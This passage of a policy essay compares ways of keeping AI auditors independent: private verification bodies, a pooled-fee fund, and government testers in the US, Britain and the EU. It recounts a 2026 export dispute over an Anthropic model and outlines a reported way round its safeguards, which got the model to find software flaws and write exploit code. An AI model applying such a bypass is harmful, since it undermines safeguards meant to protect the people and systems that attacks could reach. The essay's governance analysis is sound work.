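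Wilf-Townsend thinks officials would mainly influence private auditors when granting or reviewing a licence, whereas they can direct an agency's work every day. The auditors would also know enough to tell the public whether a claim like Lutnick's was plausible. Both features would protect companies from a hostile government, and the public from a future administration that wanted to go easy on a favoured company. He also cites the older arguments that agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries and to change their rules quickly. He doesn't think auditors can or should be wholly independent of government, and he warns that a badly designed private system could be worse than a well-run agency.

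Freedman is more enthusiastic in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, though he runs Fathom and is promoting his own organisation's model. He argues that legal tenure never protected regulators as well as people thought, because a commissioner who defied a president could still suffer for it. He proposes that CAISI and competing IVOs measure how dangerous a system is, and that elected officials separately decide what to do about it. Since Congress, the states and the public could all use the findings, no single office could suppress them. He also writes that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills establishing independent verification, which overstates Virginia's study.

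### Three objections

Private auditors depend on their clients instead of a president. Wilf-Townsend himself cites the Gujarat trial and the credit rating agencies as examples of this problem, and the Illinois act has the same weakness. A developer that chooses its own IVO may prefer one that finds fewer risks, although Freedman expects the IVOs that are best at finding risks to win the most work.

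Licensing also gives the president a way to influence auditors. Freedman acknowledges that CAISI's leaders answer to the commerce secretary, and both federal proposals would put licensing in the secretary's department. Under either proposal, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, could have had authority over the auditors assessing his reasons. Private status hasn't stopped the government from replacing the PCAOB's leaders.

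An IVO would still have better protection than an American inspector general, because *Slaughter* doesn't apply to private firms. American administrative law generally requires an agency to give a licence-holder written notice and a chance to correct problems before revoking a licence. But there is an exception where public safety requires faster action, and a government could easily claim it for AI. An administration could also issue short licences and decline to renew them, or license agreeable firms in the first place.

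Finally, the government can ignore what the auditors find. A reader replying to Freedman's article pointed out that in June the administration had already overridden the company's own assessment, and asked why it would respect an IVO's. Freedman's best answer is that other people could still act on the findings. That would require the findings to be public and states to keep the power to act. The draft Great American AI Act would take away some of that power.

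The same draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would help an auditor whose critical report provoked a developer into suing. But it would also prevent anyone from suing an auditor who carelessly approved a dangerous system, which would remove a financial reason for auditors to resist their clients.

### A pooled fund with assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues try to remove the client's influence altogether. In their plan, a law would make AI companies pay fees in advance into a common fund, based on the size of the company and the difficulty of the evaluation. A fund administrator, with its own governing body, would choose and pay an evaluator for each job.

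Approved IVOs would compete for the work by submitting evaluation plans. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work or hold an open competition. The company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The IVO would earn its fee by reaching agreed stages of the work, whatever it concluded, with no bonus for finding more faults.

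A separate oversight body would decide which organisations qualified as IVOs and re-examine some of their work, including a random selection. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could block. IVOs could not charge the companies they evaluate for advice on fixing the problems they found.

This would change most of the hypothetical audit year. The developer could no longer choose the most lenient firm in January or set a fee too low for the work. An arbitrator would settle the spring dispute over records. The full report would go to the oversight body as well as the developer, so officials would see any findings redacted from the public version. In December the developer could not withhold a contract, so the auditor's $2.5 million would not depend on pleasing it. The developer could still dispute a draft, but the auditor would have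 little reason to give way.

The auditor would then depend on the fund for future work and might try to please the committee that awards it. If the government appointed that committee, officials could influence the auditors through it. Kalkar and colleagues model the collection of fees partly on the PCAOB and would have a public body approve the fund's budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB, which would expose the fund to similar political pressure. They suggest that a non-governmental body could license the IVOs to protect licensing from political swings, but somebody would still have to appoint that body's members. Long fixed terms for the members would help, as would a rule that the fund's money is paid out automatically.

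Another difficulty is that only a few companies train frontier models, and few organisations can evaluate them. The Gujarat trial covered hundreds of factories, so a dishonest auditor had little chance of building a relationship with any of them. With four qualified IVOs, a developer would meet the same one every fourth year even under strict rotation, and their staff might well have friends in common. Kalkar and colleagues would also cover businesses that use AI, such as a company selling tutoring software to schools, which would bring in many more evaluators. Building up that pool would take years, and experience with tutoring software wouldn't qualify an evaluator to judge a frontier developer's security.

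Illinois could adopt part of the plan fairly easily. Its act already makes large developers share, through yearly fees, the state's cost of administering the law. Legislators could raise the fees to cover the auditors' pay and let the emergency management agency assign the auditors. They would also need to pay for random re-checks, which Gujarat left out.

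## Government AI testing bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Governments can also test AI models themselves rather than rely on private auditors. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body for this, and none depends on developers for fees or future contracts. But each belongs to a department that also promotes the AI industry.

### CAISI's place in the Commerce Department

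The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. CAISI manages agreements with developers, tests foreign models and, in theory, coordinates other agencies' work on AI risks. No statute lists these duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so the commerce secretary can change them without asking Congress.

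In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes him complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promising that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Testers with orders to enhance the products they test have some reason to rate them favorably. Earlier in 2025, the administration had targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are recent recruits with little job protection, according to Axios (2025). By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match President Trump's preferred term for AI, though many people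 still call it CAISI.

Developers let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, and that CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. Like METR, CAISI has no legal right to see a model that a developer withholds.

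### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI and dropped him within days. Сизов, citing *Washington Post* sources, reports that officials pushed him out because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A rule keeping him away from Anthropic's models would have dealt with the conflict of interest and let him keep the job.

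His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, giving no public reason. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent head in November. Its directors have no fixed term, and nobody had to give Congress reasons for dropping Burns, whereas the president must do so when removing an inspector general.

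On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to share new models with the government up to thirty days before release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order divided testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

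Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to reverse the decision and praised CAISI for publicly exposing security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Those reports embarrassed foreign companies, which American officials had no reason to protect, so the reports are weak evidence that CAISI could have published an equally harsh one about an American company. In November CAISI had still not resumed publishing (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

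The testing rules are secret too. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

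In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an official who explained the move by pointing to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters hope the move will bring CAISI more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, much as informants under the Qing emperors' system of secret memorials gained private access to the ruler while public criticism lost much of its influence.

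### The order that shut down two models

CAISI's silence mattered in June, when Lutnick barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Lutnick's ban came in a letter on 12 June and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

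Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand, but said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed it, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI handled such assessments.

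Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had only heard officials describe a narrow way round the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The method came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

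On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risks by Kessler's bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Amazon warned the US government of an easy way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. Such a flaw would have been serious because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely without safeguards, as the Center for AI Safety notes. Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which was odd because he doesn't directly oversee AI testing (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Its researchers may have been right, but a warning from a company with those interests needs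 to be checked by somebody independent.

### What a published test could have changed

The two sides disagreed about whether Amazon's method gave users more than minor help and whether weaker public models gave the same help. Testers could probably have answered both technical questions within days.

CAISI was well placed to publish its own assessment of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had published that view of the original safeguards in mid-June, Lutnick would have had to explain why he was keeping the models offline. If it had found that the method unlocked dangerous abilities, Anthropic could hardly have called the order a misunderstanding. Kessler cited CAISI to defend the order and Anthropic cited it to defend the model, but CAISI published nothing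 that would let outsiders check either of them.

A published test would not have settled how much risk to accept, and Lutnick could have overruled it. Nor could he reasonably have waited weeks for results if he feared an attack. A law could let the department restrict a model immediately, but end the restriction after ten days unless the department published the testers' findings and its reasons for continuing. The testers would need protection from dismissal, or the secretary could replace them during those ten days.

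After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power. CAISI would benefit from the help, since it gets only $10 million a year. But it would then rely on Anthropic for some of the resources it needs to test Anthropic's models, as METR relied on OpenAI when it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

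The system also became less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order. Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. Such pressure may persuade developers to let CAISI test their models, but CAISI doesn't control it, so developers have more reason to please Lutnick than to satisfy the testers.

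### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British institute in November 2023, building on a task force from earlier that year. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also try to attract AI investment. Its founding paper says it is not a regulator. It can't demand access to a model or block a release, so it has to negotiate with developers. Anthropic, for example, let it attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, alongside the American government and several private testers.

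The institute's main advantage over CAISI is its budget, which is about eight times as large and lets it hire experienced researchers and rely less on developers' help. That budget comes through the ministry, though, so ministers can reduce it.

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute have more protection than CAISI's directors. They are civil servants, so departments must by law recruit them on merit, and ministers can't normally dismiss them. But ministers decide what the institute works on. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the institute its current name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He could do this without consulting Parliament, though it may have been a sensible use of scarce experts.

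On the day in February 2025 that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its AI in public services. A similar agreement with OpenAI that July covered investment in Britain and information-sharing with the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the institute, was seeking deals with companies while its own staff tested their models. Nobody has shown that this made any test more lenient. But a harsh report could make the department's negotiations with a company awkward, and the institute has no legal right to publish one if ministers object.

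It has continued to publish. In April 2026 it published results from its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that the company had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The model completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in some attempts. Two months later American officials told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of this kind.

In November 2024 Kyle said the government would make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't direct from day to day. The government postponed the planned bill in 2025. A statute could give the institute a right of access, a fixed term for its director and freedom to publish. Staying inside the ministry also has advantages, since officials there can work closely with the intelligence agencies and brief ministers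 quickly. Developers who now cooperate voluntarily might give a body with legal powers only what the law required.

Many of the institute's leading researchers came from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The institute could hardly do its work without such people. The greater risk is that they will leave to work for those companies. British civil servants need permission to take some outside jobs within two years of leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period or ban them from lobbying.

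Those rules do not address the career interests of the politicians who back the institute. In October 2025 Sunak, who had founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said he would give the pay to charity, and the committee that reviews former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government until two years after he had left office. He no longer had any say over the institute, but future ministers with power over it may hope to work for an AI company later.

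### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024 as part of its department for digital policy. Unlike CAISI and the British institute, the Office has legal powers over developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), gives these powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the Office.

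Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate serious risks across the EU;
- require access to the model for that evaluation, including its source code;
- order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it;
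- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Refusing access can itself lead to a fine. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois audit law is $1 million. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that went on sale before August 2025 comply with the act.

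The EU's AI Office has much less protection from the European Commission than from developers. Its head is a Commission official whose term is not fixed by law, and the Commission decides whether to fine a company or withdraw a model from the market. The EU's treaties require the Commission to be independent of national governments, which should prevent France, say, from ordering the Office to spare a French company. But the Commission runs the EU's trade policy and wants Europe to adopt AI faster. The Office shares the aim of faster adoption, because the decision that created it also gave it the task of supporting innovation.

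Having the same officials promote and regulate AI can help with both tasks. Officials who fund AI research learn how developers work, and companies may find it easier to follow rules written by people who understand the technology. But an official who encourages companies to build models in Europe may be reluctant to restrict one. In 1974, Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly because it decided that the Atomic Energy Commission should not both promote and regulate nuclear power.

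Trade concerns have already delayed another of the Commission's cases. In September 2025 it put off a planned fine on Google for abusing its position in online advertising, reportedly because the trade commissioner feared American retaliation. It fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. An AI case might be harder to defend, since the AI Act gives the Commission a choice of remedies and the evidence about a model's dangers is likely to be less certain.

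In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Office also supervise AI products whose maker had built the underlying model, a job the act mostly left to national authorities. One expert office might do this better than twenty-seven national ones with few specialists. But the proposal would also give more decisions to the body with the dual role, without giving its head any protection from the Commission.

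### The scientific panel

The AI Act tries to bring in outside judgement through a scientific panel, which advises the Office and can warn it about dangerous models. Article 68 requires the experts to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They must declare their interests publicly and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. The Office must maintain procedures to prevent conflicts of interest.

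Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts on AI can have up to sixty members, whom the Commission appoints for two years and may reappoint. A single four-year term would remove the temptation to please the Commission in order to be reappointed and give members more time to learn the work.

The panel's most useful power is the "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a specific risk across the EU. The Office receives the alert and the Commission decides whether to act on it, which can lead to an evaluation. If the Commission ignored an alert for commercial reasons, the public might not find out. Article 68 protects the panel well against industry, and its ban on taking instructions also applies to instructions from the Commission. Publishing each alert after a fixed period, with any dangerous details removed,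 would make that ban easier to enforce.

### Legal access and distance from government

The AI Office has the strongest right of access of the three bodies, but this doesn't make it independent of the politicians above it.

| Protection | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and tenure | No fixed term for the director | Civil service protection, no statutory term | EU staff protection, no statutory term for the head |
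| Reporting line | Commerce secretary and, informally, the White House | Ministers | European Commission |
| Money | $10 million a year | About eight times CAISI's budget, through the ministry | EU budget |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Negotiated with developers | Legal right, enforced with fines |
| Publication | Stopped in June 2026 | Continues, with no legal guarantee | Subject to the Commission and confidentiality rules |
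| Staff rules | General federal ethics rules | Civil service rules on later jobs | EU staff rules, and public declarations for panel members |

METR's team at Anthropic is in the opposite position from the AI Office. No government can dismiss the team's members, but Anthropic can end their access. A legal right of entry would solve that problem, but officials would probably want some say over who could use it.

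Europe's data protection authorities can enter premises and demand any personal data they need, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to act with "complete independence". Governments can dismiss their members early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken a similar requirement in older EU rules by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it replaced his office with a new authority. The court said the threat of early removal could lead a commissioner to obey the government.

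The AI Act gives most national authorities a weaker guarantee of independence. Article 70 requires them to work "independently, impartially and without bias" and governments to provide enough money and staff, but it sets no limit on dismissal. Italy chose two government agencies for the job, one for digital services and one for cybersecurity. Its ministers have more influence over both than over the country's data protection authority.

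The act makes an exception for most high-risk AI systems used by police, border officials and courts, whose supervisor must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The drafters evidently thought that a ministry should not control the inspectors of its own police. The act does not require the same independence of the AI Office, even though governments may also want to protect a developer whose models they use or whose investment they need.
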